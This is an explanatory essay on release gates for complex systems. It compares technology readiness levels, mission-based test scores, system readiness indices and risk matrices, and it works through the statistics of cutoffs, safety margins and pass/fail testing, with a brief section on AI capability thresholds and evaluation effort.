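# Readiness levels and continuous scores as release gates for complex systems

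## How the two kinds of release gate work

A release gate is a decision point that a complex system may pass only if it meets a stated condition. After passing, a spacecraft can fly, a weapon can be delivered to troops, or an AI model can be made public. Organisations write the condition in two main ways. Some use readiness levels, a small number of ordered categories that record how far engineers have proven a system. The best known are the technology readiness levels, numbered 1 to 9, which began at NASA. Other organisations use a continuous score, a measure that can take any value in a range, such as the probability that a mission will fail.

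A release decision has only two outcomes, go and no-go, but the evidence for it comes in degrees. A missile might hit 43 targets out of 50, for example, with most of the misses at night. Somebody has to convert that evidence into a yes or a no. Even a programme that reports a continuous score, such as a 0.94 chance of success, needs a cutoff between pass and fail. An organisation can choose when the conversion happens, who does it and where the cutoff lies. With readiness levels, technical assessors convert the evidence early, one component at a time, by judging, for instance, that a component meets level 5 but not level 6. The official at the gate then sees a row of single digits. A continuous score keeps more of the detail until the end, and whoever sets the cutoff does the converting.

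Either procedure can produce a false pass, which releases a system that the organisation should have held, or a false stop, which holds one that it should have released. With the same evidence, a stricter cutoff produces fewer false passes but more false stops. Some organisations also allow for measurement error by adding a safety margin between the pass mark and the point of real concern.

### Technology readiness levels

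Stan Sadin, a researcher at NASA headquarters, devised the first readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA formally defined in 1989, and a nine-level version followed in the 1990s. The US Department of Defense (DoD) began its own readiness assessments that same decade, and the European Space Agency and the European Union's research programmes adopted the scale later. Much of the detail below comes from the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, wrote with advice from more than 180 experts.

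A technology moves up the scale as engineers test it in a more finished form, joined to more of the surrounding system, and in conditions closer to real use. The table summarizes the definitions and exit criteria in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. A breadboard is a rough working assembly that demonstrates the function but doesn't have the final form. A relevant environment reproduces the aspects of real use that put the technology at risk.

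| Level | What exists | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Peer-reviewed research |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | Written account of feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis and experiments that bear out predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Component or breadboard working in a laboratory | Test performance that agrees with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
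| 5 | Component or breadboard working in a relevant environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions; a definition of scaling requirements |
| 6 | System or subsystem prototype working in a relevant environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions |
| 7 | System prototype working in the operational environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions |
| 8 | Final system, qualified through test and demonstration | Test performance that verifies predictions |
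| 9 | Final system, proven in an actual mission | Mission results |

NASA's wording for level 6 is inconsistent. The short definition puts the prototype in an operational environment, the same as at level 7, but the hardware description beside it puts the prototype in a relevant environment, as do GAO and the table here. The inconsistency matters because programmes often set their pass mark at one of these two levels. GAO also warns that "relevant environment" and "operational environment" often mean different things to different organisations.

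For levels 3 to 8, the evidence column lists some form of agreement between measured and predicted performance. This tests how well engineers understand the technology. In principle, a part with mediocre performance can meet the requirement if the analysis predicted it.

The programme manager or technology developer begins an assessment by drafting a plan that names the candidates for the list of critical technologies and the expertise the assessment team will need. GAO counts a technology as critical if it is new or used in a new way, and if the system needs it to meet its operational requirements within the planned cost and schedule. The team works through the work breakdown structure, a chart that divides the system into its parts, to find these technologies and records why it left others out. An old and trusted component can return to the list when its form changes or when it moves to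 an environment it was not qualified for. The selection matters because only technologies on the list receive a readiness level.

The team then agrees with the programme manager on which kinds of evidence will count, and gathers that evidence. It checks that the test article and test environment were acceptable, and assigns each critical technology a level based on test reports, requirements documents and schematics. GAO asks for team members who are independent and objective, and they often come from outside the programme office. Management checks the report for factual accuracy and responds to the ratings in writing, including any disagreement. The experts GAO consulted said a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

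A list of readiness ratings becomes a gate when a rule sets the minimum level needed to pass. Under the Pentagon's rule, as Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi described it in a 2009 review of assessment methods, every critical technology had to reach level 6 before Milestone B and level 7 before Milestone C. Milestone B opens full engineering development and Milestone C opens low-rate production, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Because the requirement covers every critical technology, a system is only as ready as its least ready critical part. A system with eleven technologies at level 8 and one at level 5 fails at Milestone B, just as it would with all twelve at level 5. Taking the minimum also has a technical advantage over averaging, because it relies only on the order of the levels. An average would also rely on the distances between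 them, which an ordinal scale does not define.

GAO's own standard is somewhat stricter than the 2009 rule. GAO calls for at least level 6, and preferably 7, before product development starts, and it considers a project below level 7 at its preliminary design review to lack a solid technical basis for its design.

A technology that falls below the required readiness level does not automatically stop the programme. In the process Azizian and colleagues described, a deputy under secretary could accept the assessment, accept it with reservations or reject it. The official in charge of the milestone could then restructure the programme around mature technologies, delay it, relax the requirements, or ask for a plan explaining why it should proceed anyway. The department could also grant a waiver on national security grounds.

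GAO states that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level to a project or determine whether the project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. The assessment identifies one source of risk, immature technology, but does not quantify it. Finding out whether programmes with higher readiness levels turn out better would require checking their records. Azizian and colleagues collected sharper criticisms from earlier writers, who said that the levels omit the connections between technologies, where systems often fail, and do not measure how well a technology performs against any set of performance criteria.

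### Mission-based assessment

A mission-based assessment directly estimates how well a system does its intended tasks under the conditions in which people will use it. *Mission-Based T&E* (Wilcox, 2009), a tutorial from the US Army Evaluation Center, lays out the Army's procedure for mission-based test and evaluation in 19 steps. OPTEVFOR's *MBTD / IEF Checklist* sets out a step-by-step procedure for the US Navy's operational testers.

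Evaluators start with the mission of the unit that will use the equipment and break it into tasks. For an aircraft that resupplies a brigade, the tasks are to ready the aircraft, load it, fly it, unload it and shut it down. They divide flying further into take-off, departure from the local area, flight to the destination, approach and landing. Wilcox kept separate lists for conditional tasks, such as evading a heat-seeking missile, which arise only when something triggers them, and for enabling tasks, such as training and maintenance. The evaluators then match each task to the components that support it.

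The next step is to define measures for the task and for the equipment. *Mission Based T&E Progress* (Wilcox, 2011) lists measures for the task of direct fire on a target, including the time to attack, the probability of a kill, the percentage of targets engaged and the percentage of collateral damage. Each measure needs a formula, a source of data and a standard. The standard usually comes from the requirements document or the performance of the older system. If neither exists, the evaluators propose an expected level and agree on it with the rest of the test team.

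The links between equipment and task let evaluators express a technical shortfall in operational terms. In one of Wilcox's examples, an aircraft's radios lacked the fine frequency spacing that air traffic control uses in some regions. The evaluators traced the effect of this shortfall up through the tasks of controlling the aircraft and flying to a destination. They concluded, in terms a commander could act on, that the crew could operate in airspace worldwide except in two regions, where it had to keep to visual flight rules.

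Then the testers choose the conditions. Wilcox had them write down every condition that matters, such as terrain, light, threats and countermeasures, before they looked at what the available tests could cover. They documented the conditions that the tests could not cover as a limitation of the test. The Pentagon's instruction on operational testing (DoD, 2024) similarly requires trained operators, production-representative equipment and the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes. Contractor staff may take part only as much as they would in real operations. A major programme must undergo an initial operational test of this kind before full-rate production.

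Nobody can test every combination of conditions, so testers sample. In 2012, DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, taught its staff to use design of experiments, a statistical method for planning trials that vary several factors together, so that a limited number of trials covers the range of use. It offered three measures for a test plan: breadth of coverage, confidence level, and power, the probability that the test will detect a real effect of a given size. Sampling works less well when performance between the tested points is hard to predict. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the performance of black-box software and AI components in untested scenarios is unknown.

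Who picks the conditions matters as much as how many there are. Under the definition of an operational environment in DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, users choose the conditions for the Pentagon's fast-track programmes in coordination with an independent test agency. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes how Army testers evaluated the SGT STOUT, a short-range air-defence vehicle. They joined exercises that units had already planned for 2024 and watched soldiers operate and maintain the vehicle against representative threats.

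The trials yield a success rate for each condition. A gate should take into account the confidence interval around each rate, because a rate estimated from few trials is less certain. Six successes in ten trials give an estimate of 0.60, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.88. Sixty successes in a hundred give the same estimate, but the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.70.

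For a single overall score, analysts weight each success rate by the share of use that they expect in that condition and add up the results:

overall score = (share of use₁ × success rate₁) + (share of use₂ × success rate₂) + …

In practice, the Army's procedure did not go this far. Wilcox reported in 2011 that his colleagues were still developing a way to combine results into an overall judgement of effectiveness, suitability and survivability. In the meantime, although the Army had mission-based evidence, evaluators still based much of that judgement on a checklist of whether the system had met its technical requirements. Where a task had no standard, they relied on military judgement alone.

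### What an overall score can conceal

Suppose that a system will work in three conditions, which make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its use, and that its true success rates are these:

| Condition | Share of use | Success rate | Failures per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.99 | 6 |
| Moderate | 30% | 0.95 | 15 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.60 | 40 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.939 | 61 |

The overall score is 0.594 + 0.285 + 0.060 = 0.939. In the hard condition, which makes up a tenth of its use, the system fails two times in five, and this produces about two thirds of all its failures. Most readers would take 0.939 to mean a good system with an occasional fault, so a score can conceal risk just as a level can.

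A cutoff on the overall score offers little protection against failure in hard missions. If the gate requires 0.90, the easy and moderate conditions contribute 0.879, so the system passes as long as it succeeds in about 21 per cent of hard missions. The weights are also forecasts of how often each condition will occur, and an enemy who learns of the weakness will try to make the hard condition more common. If that condition grows to 30 per cent of use and the easy condition shrinks to 40 per cent, the same system scores 0.861 and fails.

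Testing each condition in proportion to its use makes the problem harder to see. Only ten of 100 trial missions would fall in the hard condition, so the interval for its success rate would run from about 0.26 to 0.88, while the interval for the overall score would be 0.90 to 0.98. If the testers move twenty missions from the easy condition to the hard one, and 18 of the 30 hard missions succeed, the interval for the hard condition narrows to about 0.41 to 0.77. The overall estimate also becomes slightly more precise, because results in the easy condition vary so little that sixty trials were more than necessary.

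Even with the 0.90 to 0.98 interval, someone has to decide which value to compare with the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.92, the system passes if the rule uses the best estimate and fails if it uses the lower end of the interval. Using the lower end is one way to build in a safety margin, and a sponsor can then earn a pass by paying for more tests to narrow the interval.

### Hybrid gates

A hybrid gate combines a continuous score with fixed limits that good results elsewhere cannot offset. In the example, the gate might require an overall score of at least 0.90 and a success rate of at least 0.80 in every condition. The system meets the overall requirement but fails in the hard condition. Its sponsor can then repair the weakness or accept a narrower release. If the release excludes the hard condition, the score over the remaining use is 0.977, and the decision is much like the one about the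 aircraft with inadequate radios, which could fly normally outside two regions.

USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *T&EO-MSS* (2026), an unofficial draft for scoring soldiers in training, marks certain steps as critical. A trainee who fails any of these gets an automatic no-go, while the evaluator weighs the remaining steps together. The readiness rule for critical technologies is similar, since a strong component cannot make up for a weak one.

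Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Each is another cutoff that somebody must choose and defend, and each needs enough trials to support a verdict. Ten missions in the hard condition could not show convincingly that a success rate lay above 0.80. Whether a system passes a limit on every condition also depends on how the evaluators define the conditions. If they merge hard and moderate into one category, its success rate is 0.8625, and the same system passes the same limit. The categories therefore have to be set before the results come in, preferably by someone with no stake in the results.

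Large Pentagon programmes combine the two kinds of gate by using them in sequence. At Milestone B no complete system exists to send on a mission, so the programme rates its technologies. Evaluators can make an early operational assessment then, but it may rest on documents, models and component tests. Once representative equipment exists, decisions can rely more on operational testing. The companion manual on test strategy, also DoD (2024), requires each programme to list, for each decision, the measures and criteria that the system must meet before it proceeds. It also calls for risk to be expressed in numbers where possible. Under this scheme, an organisation need not use one kind of gate for the whole life of a system, and the choice may well differ between an early commitment of money and a final decision to field the system.

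### Readiness levels and danger levels

Technology readiness levels certify an achievement, and the sponsor wants a high rating. According to GAO, programme managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding, and contractors may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before a contract is awarded. The independent team exists largely to counter this pressure.

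Other levels indicate danger, such as hazard categories for equipment and facilities and capability thresholds for AI. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers benefit from a low danger rating because a high one brings expense and delay. Gaming, which means raising or lowering a measured result without a matching change in the thing measured, therefore pushes readiness ratings up and danger ratings down. The cautious way to combine ratings also differs. A system's overall readiness should be the lowest rating among its critical parts, whereas its overall danger should be the highest rating among its abilities.

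The most important difference is probably how the two gates treat missing evidence. An untested technology stays at a low readiness level, which blocks its release. If nobody tests a system for a dangerous ability, its danger rating also stays low, but a low danger rating allows release. Unless the policy states that missing evidence counts against release, the system's sponsor can pass the gate and save money by not testing.

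The testers' effort matters in a similar way. The sponsor of a new engine has a strong incentive to prepare it well for its trials, and a careless test will usually make the engine look worse than it is. A careless test for a dangerous ability makes the system look safer than it is, so a reviewer who reads a low danger rating needs to know how hard the testers tried to bring the ability out, how much time and what tools they had, and how likely they were to find it if it were there. That likelihood is the test's statistical power, which a reviewer can't work out from the level alone.

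## What measurement and decision theory say

### Risk hidden within a level

Suppose an organisation sorts launch vehicles into levels by their probability of failure per mission, and one level runs from 0.001 to 0.01. Vehicle A fails with probability 0.0011 and vehicle B with probability 0.0099, so both get this level and pass a gate that accepts it. Vehicle C fails with probability 0.0101, so it falls in the next level and does not pass.

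If failures are independent and the probability p stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in n missions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 200 missions the vehicles compare as follows:

| Vehicle | Failure probability per mission | Gate decision | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0011 | Pass | 20% | 0.22 |
| B | 0.0099 | Pass | 86% | 1.98 |
| C | 0.0101 | Stop | 87% | 2.02 |

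The gate treats A and B alike, although B fails nine times as often. It also separates B from C, although they are practically the same vehicle. Testers would need about three million trials of each to tell them apart with ordinary statistical confidence. A continuous score would show the gap between A and B, but it would not help with B and C, because a cutoff at 0.01 passes one and stops the other whether it is the edge of a level or a point on a score.

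### Choosing the cutoff

Decision theory offers a way to place the cutoff. Let B be the benefit of flying a mission and L the loss if the mission fails. Flying is then worth B − pL on average, and staying on the ground is worth nothing, so the organisation should release the vehicle when

p < B/L

With B = 1 and L = 200, the cutoff is 0.005. If a failed mission also loses the benefit, the cutoff becomes B/(B + L), or 1/201, which is almost the same.

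By this standard, vehicle A gains 0.78 units per mission, while B loses 0.98 and C loses 1.02. The cutoff falls within the level from 0.001 to 0.01, so an official who knows only the level must make the same decision about A and B, and will be wrong about one of them. Accepting vehicles at this level loses 196 units over 200 missions of B, while rejecting them forgoes 156 units over 200 missions of A.

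If the organisation had drawn the boundary at 0.005, the official could have made both decisions correctly from the level alone, because every vehicle below the cutoff gets the same treatment. For a single decision with known stakes, then, a continuous score has no theoretical advantage over a well-placed level. Mistakes close to the boundary also do little harm. Wrongly releasing a vehicle at 0.0051 loses only 0.02 per mission.

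The hard part is estimating B and L. Both must be in the same units, which may mean comparing the value of a scientific result with the lives of a crew. The rule also adds up losses mission by mission, so a programme that could not survive one failure has to include its own collapse in L. When p is uncertain, the rule uses its average, so an engineer who thinks 0.001 and 0.011 are equally likely should use 0.006 and hold the vehicle.

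### When a good cutoff stops being good

Problems arise when people use a level for a decision other than the one its cutoff was set for. Suppose someone proposes a vehicle that passed a gate with a failure-probability cutoff of 0.005 for a crewed mission with the same benefit but a loss of 1,000. The cutoff for that mission is 0.001. A vehicle at 0.0002 would gain 0.8 per mission and one at 0.0048 would lose 3.8, but both passed the first gate. For a cheap cargo flight with a loss of 50, the cutoff rises to 0.02, and some of the vehicles that the first gate stopped would be worth flying.

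Combining levels causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a mission needs two stages to work, the stages fail independently, and each has passed a gate with a failure-probability cutoff of 0.005. If each stage has a failure probability of 0.001, the combined probability is about 0.002, which meets the cutoff. If each has a failure probability of 0.004, the combined probability is about 0.008, which doesn't. Both stages pass in either case, so a reviewer can't tell from the passes alone whether the mission meets the cutoff.

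Levels also make new evidence hard to use. If engineers discover that cold weather doubles the failure rate, a vehicle at 0.001 moves to 0.002 and remains acceptable, while one at 0.004 moves to 0.008 and should stay on the ground. Officials can redo this calculation if they kept the scores, but they have to order a new assessment if they kept only the levels.

Finer levels reduce all of these losses, and a scale with enough levels amounts to a rounded score. Keeping the score on file and using the level for the gate is usually simpler.

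### Arithmetic on level numbers

So far the levels have had known probabilities behind them. Technology readiness levels have only their order, and that makes averages of them unreliable.

Readiness levels form an ordinal scale, so the order of the numbers is meaningful but the spacing between them carries no information about the hardware. Averages depend on that spacing. If one system has technologies at levels 9 and 3, and another has technologies at levels 7 and 6, their averages are 6 and 6.5, so the second system looks readier. Squaring each level number keeps the levels in the same order, but the averages become 45 and 42.5, and the first system looks readier. Ranking by the minimum avoids this reversal, since the second system has the higher minimum under either numbering.

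A published case shows the same effect with more realistic spacing. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) compares two sets of six technologies from an earlier study of schedule risk. One set had every technology at level 6, and the other had levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8, so both averaged 6. The paper then replaces the levels with rescaled values from Conrow (2009), who estimated the distances between levels from the resources that each step consumes. The averages became 2.7 for the first set and 3.4 for the second.

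However, the rescaled average rated the mixed set as more mature, even though the earlier study had found that the uniform set carried less schedule risk. Bakke and Haskins left open whether programmes should bring every technology close to level 7 or the scale is a poor basis for calculation. Both may be true. Even with correct distances between levels, a high score for one component can hide a low score for another in an average.

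### The system readiness level

The best-known attempt to calculate with readiness levels was designed to include the connections between technologies, which technology readiness levels leave out. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two separately evaluated technologies used different units. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) therefore rates every connection on a nine-level scale of integration readiness. Level 1 means that engineers have identified an interface, and level 9 means that the integration has worked in actual missions. The system readiness level, or SRL, combines the technology and integration ratings into one number between 0 and 1.

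To calculate it, the assessor divides every technology level T and every integration level I by 9. Each technology then gets a component score:

component scoreᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ (Iᵢⱼ/9) × (Tⱼ/9)

The sum covers the technology itself and every technology connected to it, and nᵢ is the number of terms. A technology's integration with itself counts as 9. The SRL is the plain average of the component scores.

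In a worked example with notional ratings, Sauser and colleagues applied the formula to 20 technologies in a command-and-control system for US Navy ships. The SRL came to 0.76, which falls within the range for system development and demonstration (0.60 to 0.79) in their table of acquisition phases. Production begins at 0.80. One technology had readiness level 9, but both its connections were at level 5. Its component score of 0.58 put it a phase behind the system as a whole, which the technology level alone would not have shown. They recommended looking at the whole spread of component scores and warned against judging a system by the overall score alone.

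The formula nevertheless multiplies and averages ordinal numbers. For two technologies joined by a connection at level 9, it reduces to the average of the technology levels divided by 9. The pair (9, 3) scores 0.67 and the pair (7, 6) scores 0.72. If the labels are squared and the divisor becomes 81, the scores are 0.56 and 0.52, and the ranking flips again. Both original scores fall in the development phase. But the Pentagon's old rule required level 6 at Milestone B, so the technology at level 3 would have kept the first system out of that phase.

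Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, criticized the formula using an example with three technologies at readiness levels 9, 6 and 6. The connection between the first and second has barely begun, at level 1, and the one between the second and third is at level 7. The SRL is 0.52. If the designers add a connection at level 9 between the first and third technologies, the SRL rises to 0.58, although none of the existing parts has improved. The third technology's component score rises from 0.59 to 0.73, which is higher than its own readiness level of 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

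The anomaly also occurs in Sauser and colleagues' own Navy example, where a technology at level 6 has four level-9 connections. That technology is worth 0.67 by itself but has a component score of 0.72. Their definition of integration level 9 would rule out the previous example, because it requires the connected technologies to have reached level 9 too, but their Navy example does not follow that definition.

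The SRL also depends on scoring conventions. An earlier version counted an absent connection as 9, but the developers changed this to 0 after finding that 9 raised the SRL.

The developers of the System Readiness Level (SRL) compared it to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordinal grades into numbers. They acknowledged that the SRL can track one system's progress but can't reliably compare two systems. Kujawski objected that a grade average doesn't multiply grades, and that high scores elsewhere should not let a project pass when a critical technology is failing.

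The narrower claim has some support in measurement theory. If the design stays fixed and no level falls, any rise in a level raises the SRL, however the levels are spaced, so a rising score is a valid sign of progress. This is not guaranteed when one level rises while another falls, or when the designers add a connection. The argument also covers only the direction of change, so it can't justify a cutoff at 0.80.

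Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, made the measurement argument more strongly, calling matrix operations on these levels "meaningless" and the resulting metric potentially misleading. Sauser had replied to the earlier criticism by email that the SRL was "working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". This is weak evidence of validity, since customers may like a number because it makes reporting easier. In 2009, Sauser and colleagues had themselves called for trials on real programmes to test whether the formula was valid.

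For the three-technology example, Kujawski proposed reporting the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level as a pair, (6, 1). He also suggested counting how many technologies and connections sit at each level. Either method would show the connection at level 1, which an SRL of 0.52 hides. He conceded that neither estimates the cost or schedule risk of the next phase, and for that he recommended quantitative risk analysis.

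McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) derived four properties that a system readiness measure should have and found that tropical algebra meets them, in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*. In its usual form, this algebra replaces addition with taking the minimum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. Taking the minimum is valid on an ordinal scale because it uses only the order of the levels, but a formula that adds a technology level to an integration level would still depend on the spacing of the labels. A minimum also lets one immature part determine the result even if that part hardly matters, so the result depends heavily on which parts are counted.

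The SRL is still used despite the criticism. In a talk, *The TRA Tool*, Popovich (2025), a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, described software that calculates it automatically from a digital model of a design, along with the lowest and average technology levels. He considered those two measures too simple for a complex system, but he also warned that the SRL's "definitions don't always match the math". The SRL's inputs are still people's judgements on two ordinal scales, and its decimal places come from division. An earlier review by Azizian and colleagues nonetheless classed it among quantitative techniques, which they considered relatively objective and precise.

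### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines two ordinal scales, one for the likelihood of a hazard and one for its severity. Each cell has a colour, commonly green, yellow or red, and at a release gate a red hazard may delay the release. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that national and military standards had encouraged organisations to adopt risk matrices, although little research had tested whether the matrices improved decisions. He compared the matrices' colours with quantitative risk, meaning probability multiplied by severity.

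Cox began with three requirements, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises. Every red hazard should carry more risk than every green one. Hazards with equal risk should have the same colour as far as possible. A small change in likelihood or severity should not turn a hazard from green to red or from red to green.

These modest requirements restrict the matrix. If the scales start at zero, the column for the lowest likelihood and the row for the lowest severity can't contain a red cell, because they include hazards with almost no chance of happening or almost no severity. A red cell also can't share an edge with a green one, because a hazard on the green side could carry more risk than one on the red side. For example, the two could be almost equally likely, but the one on the green side could be more severe. In a three-by-three matrix that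 satisfies the requirements, only the cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, five cells are green and three are yellow.

Such a matrix guarantees the right order for two hazards only when one is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, about 12 per cent of random pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9) meet this condition. Cox suggested that the share could be below 10 per cent for typical matrices. In the remaining pairs, the hazards may share a colour despite very different risks, a problem known as range compression, or may even be ranked in the wrong order.

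A risk matrix often ranks hazards in the wrong order when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. An example is a two-by-two matrix in which both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so it is green, and its risk (probability times severity) is 0.14. One with probability 0.70 and severity 0.05 is high on one scale, so it is yellow and ranks above green, but its risk is only 0.035. Every green hazard in this example has a risk above 0.125 and every yellow hazard a risk below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two colors wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right.

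Eight to Late (2009) points out that Cox's basic error rates assume that probability and severity are independent and evenly distributed, and that his worse-than-random result requires a negative correlation between them. The blog also notes that such correlations are common in practice. They seem especially likely in a mature system, because engineers tend to remove hazards that are both frequent and severe before the design reaches a gate.

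Logarithmic scales can prevent some of the errors. If each category on both axes covers a tenfold range, the category numbers are rounded logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying probability by severity. Two hazards whose sums differ by two or more then always appear in the right order. However, hazards in the same cell can still differ in risk by a factor of almost 100, and those whose sums differ by one can appear in the wrong order. This approach also requires a numerical scale for severity. The UK's National Risk Register uses likelihood categories that increase by a factor of five, but its impact scale is ordinal.

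Defenders of risk matrices stress their use in meetings. Julian Talbot (2018) argued that they encourage discussion, bring some consistency to priorities and focus decision-makers on the highest risks, but accepted that biased or inexperienced users can produce misleading ratings. These benefits are compatible with Cox's mathematics, since a matrix can prompt useful discussion even if it ranks hazards inaccurately, but they are a weaker defence of a gate at which the colour determines the outcome.

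Critics disagree about how much can be fixed. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, examined 30 papers that demonstrated risk matrices and promoted them as best practice. The reviewers thought some of the flaws could be corrected and others were more problematic. They discussed range compression and centring bias, which is people's tendency to choose the middle categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices entirely with quantitative methods. That recommendation assumes analysts can estimate the probabilities. If they can't, a matrix may be all they have. Its cell boundaries should at least be numerical, and it should not be the only record of the hazard.

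### Error near a cutoff

Testers can only estimate a system's true failure probability or success rate. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if they repeated the test. When the errors are symmetrical, a system whose true performance is exactly at the cutoff passes half the time. This applies to levels as well as scores, because assessors also assign levels from imperfect evidence.

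A safety margin reduces the chance of a false pass. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 5 per cent of estimates are better than the true value by more than 1.645 standard errors. Setting the pass mark 1.645 standard errors beyond the cutoff therefore gives a system exactly at the cutoff a 5 per cent chance of passing, and any worse system a smaller chance.

Suppose a system needs a true success rate of at least 0.90 and the testers run 100 trials. The standard error at the cutoff is √(0.90 × 0.10/100), or 0.03, so the margin is 0.049 and the pass mark is about 0.95. With 400 trials, the standard error halves and the pass mark drops to about 0.925. These figures use the normal distribution as an approximation. A system with a true rate of 0.90 has a 5.8 per cent chance of at least 95 successes in 100 trials, so a strict 5 per cent limit requires 96 successes.

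The margin causes false stops. If 96 successes are required, a system with a true success rate of 0.95, clearly better than the standard, passes only 44 per cent of the time. Only more trials can reduce both kinds of error at once. The 5 per cent limit applies only to a single attempt. If a sponsor may repeat the test until the system passes, and each attempt is independent, a system exactly at the standard has a 23 per cent chance of passing within five tries.

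The 5 per cent figure is a convention, and the B/L rule does not imply it. If officials know nothing beyond an unbiased estimate, their average for p is roughly that estimate, and they should release the system whenever the estimate is below B/L. The loss L already reflects how bad a failure would be. A margin still makes sense if most systems that reach the gate are poor, if the measurement tends to make them look better than they are, or if a release is irreversible while a held system can be tested again. The size of the margin should depend on how strongly these reasons apply, and may be larger or smaller than 1.645 standard errors.

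The more systems lie near a cutoff, the more decisions depend on its exact value. In *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rated 21 public datasets that developers use to train and test AI for the construction industry. For four of the 30 attributes, software measured the share of checks that a dataset passed, such as whether files opened correctly or labels were complete. A share of at least 0.90 scored 1, a share from 0.70 up to 0.90 scored 0.5, and anything lower scored 0. They then tried all four combinations of an upper cutoff at 0.90 or 0.95 and a lower one at 0.60 or 0.70.

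Of 76 ratings, 75 stayed the same under every combination of cutoffs. The exception was a dataset that had passed 94.3 per cent of its integrity checks, and its rating dropped from 1 to 0.5 when the upper cutoff rose to 0.95. This fits the theory that cutoffs matter only for cases near them, but the test was easy because 74 of the 76 ratings were already at the top score under the original cutoffs and no measurement fell between 0.60 and 0.70. If the measurements had been evenly spread from 0 to 1, the same changes would have affected about 15 per cent of ratings. Hou and colleagues did not claim to have found the best cutoffs and advised reporting the underlying share for cases near a boundary.

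A release gate is likely to have more borderline cases than this, because developers have less reason to keep improving a system once it passes. Popovich remarked that technologies at level 6 or above generally avoid scrutiny. An organisation can test how much its decisions depend on the exact cutoff by using the method of Hou and colleagues, which is to move the cutoff by a plausible amount and count the decisions that change.

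### Pass/fail results and measured results

Testers also lose information when they reduce each trial to pass or fail before anyone calculates a score. For example, if a lander must touch down below a certain speed, testers can record the speed of each landing or only whether it was below the limit.

Statisticians measure the difference with Fisher information, which indicates how precisely each trial pins down an unknown quantity. Assume that landing speeds follow a normal distribution with a known spread. Relative to recording the speed, a pass/fail result keeps this share of the information about the average:

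φ(z)² / [P(1 − P)]

Here P is the share of landings that fail, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the limit. If the limit lies at the median, half the landings fail and the height is 1/√(2π). The numerator is then 1/(2π), the denominator is 1/4, and the result is 2/π, or 64 per cent. The testers would need 157 pass/fail trials to learn as much as they would from 100 measured ones.

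At a release gate, failures are usually much rarer than that, and the loss is far greater:

| Share of trials that fail | Information kept | Pass/fail trials equal to 100 measured trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 10% | 34% | 292 |
| 5% | 22% | 447 |
| 1% | 7% | about 1,390 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 8,800 |

When nearly every landing passes, another pass adds little information, but the measured speed still shows whether the lander met the limit easily or only just.

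This is why pass/fail demonstrations of high reliability need so many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with a rate of exactly 1 per cent would complete it no more than 5 per cent of the time. That means 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires 299 trials. A single failure raises the requirement to 473. For the earlier cutoff of 0.005, testers need 598 trials without a failure, and for 0.001 they need 2,995. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.001, a tenth of the 1 per cent limit, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so falling short.

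Measured speeds can support the same conclusion with far fewer landings. If the speeds are normally distributed, 50 landings are enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided the average speed is at least 2.86 sample standard deviations below the limit. A lander with a true failure rate of 0.001 would meet this condition about three times in four, roughly as often as it would complete the 299 pass/fail trials without a failure.

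The saving depends on the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution where the rare fast landings lie. If the limit is 3.09 standard deviations above the average, 0.1 per cent of landings exceed it under a normal distribution, and 0.64 per cent do under a heavier-tailed distribution with the same average and spread (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). If the limit is 4.5 standard deviations above the average, about 3 landings per million fail under the normal distribution and about 2,200 under the heavier-tailed one. Fifty landings will seldom include any that far out, so they can't show which distribution is right.

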